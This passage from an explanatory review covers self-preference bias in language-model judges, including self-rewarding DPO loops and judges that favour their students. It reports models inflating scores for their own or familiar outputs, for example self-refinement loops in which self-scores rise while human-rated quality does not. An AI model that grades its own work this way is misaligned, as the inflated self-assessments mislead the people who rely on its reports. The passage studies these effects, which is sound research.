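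These scores measure a judge's bias toward its student, a separate model, rather than a tuned model's bias toward itself. The experiment never changes the judge. Still, the scores suggest how self-preference could arise without any preference step. If a developer trains a model on answers from an earlier version, the new model may inherit both its writing style and its preferences as a judge from that version.

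The bias can also pass through more than one generation of models. When Li and colleagues used the students' answers to train new Mistral students, the original judges still favoured their own descendants, with average scores of 19.3% and 22.3%. The effect was smaller, at 8.9%, when the judge came from the same series as the large model that wrote the training answers, such as GPT-4-Turbo for GPT-4o.

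The judges apparently didn't need to recognise their students to favour them. When asked whether a text came from their student, the judges were right between 30% and 53% of the time. A small classifier could tell the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy, so the texts carried identifiable features. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT-4o's and Gemini's students from 17.5% to 9.0%. These results fit a preference for familiar style better than explicit recognition.

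### Models that label their own preference data

In Li and colleagues' DPO experiment, the labels came from a separate judge. If a model labels its own training data, any bias in its labels can feed back into both its answers and its later judgments. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) introduced this kind of training. The model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them as a judge, and trains by DPO on the resulting pairs, and the improved model then repeats the process. According to the paper, the model gets better at both answering and judging.

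The model wrote both answers in each pair, so a simple preference for its own text can't affect these labels, but a preference for particular features can. Suppose a judge overrates answers that end with a cheerful summary. It will tend to choose them, DPO will make the model write more of them, and the judge may go on overrating them. When the model's answers are later compared with those of a model that ends its answers more plainly, the judge's preference for cheerful summaries will look like self-preference.

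Choosing the highest-scoring answer also favours answers the judge has overrated. If seven answers are equally good and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a point, the winner is overrated by about 0.68 points on average. Errors that change at random from one prompt to the next should do little lasting harm, but the model being trained would learn any consistent preference the judge has.

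Some versions replace the prompted verdict with a probability. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a DPO-trained model uses its implicit reward to label new pairs. The theoretical analysis in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses the log probability the model gives an answer as the reward. That reward depends only on how predictable the answer is to the model, but it still doesn't always favour the model's own answers. In the two-answer example, the tuned model gives its own answers an average log probability of −0.50, and gives those of a rival that always answers A an average of −0.22.

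*J-Zero* (2026), which started from Qwen3-4B-Base, tested whether self-made labels stay accurate as training goes on by having Claude Opus 4.8 compare the two answers in each training pair. When the answers came from two different roles in the system, Claude's choice matched the label more than 60% of the time in every round. Agreement fell for the other type of pair, which the paper attributes to harder prompts rather than unreliable labels.

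*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) did something similar for software agents that judge pairs of their own successful attempts. Every ten training steps, it compared 200 of the model's verdicts with those of Kimi K2.5, an outside model. Agreement was generally 0.6 to 0.7 on macro F1, a measure that gives each possible verdict equal weight, and fell somewhat late in training. The drop could mean that the model's judgment got worse or that its preferences diverged from Kimi's. This comparison can't detect self-preference, because both attempts in each pair come from the same model.

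A preference for long answers does build up over the rounds. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to judge both its answers and its judgments of them, reports that choosing the highest-scoring answer makes answers longer with each round. When the team instead chose the shortest answer among those with scores near the top, average length hardly changed over four rounds. The model also favoured longer judgments when it compared its own.

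Xu, Zhu and colleagues (*Pride and Prejudice*, 2024) came closer to measuring bias in a repeated loop, but did not train the models. They had models criticise and rewrite their own translations ten times, keeping a new version only if the model gave it a higher score. On 50 translations from Yoruba, GPT-4's scores started 8.1 points above a human rater's on a 25-point scale and ended 14.6 points above. Gemini's gap rose from 9.6 to 17.6 points, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The human scores showed no measurable improvement in the translations.

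Xu and colleagues call this self-bias, but the models scored only their own translations, so the excess could also come from general leniency. The loop would inflate the scores of any judge that makes errors, because it keeps a rewrite whenever the judge overrates it enough. They also report self-bias in a self-rewarding system, but that experiment varied the number of sampled answers, not the number of training rounds.

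No published study appears to measure self-preference from one round of self-labelled training to the next. Such a study would have each round's model judge its own answers against a rival's, then check its choices against gold labels from an independent source. Training a second model for the same number of rounds on the same answers, but with human labels, would show how much of any increase came from self-labelling and how much from DPO itself.
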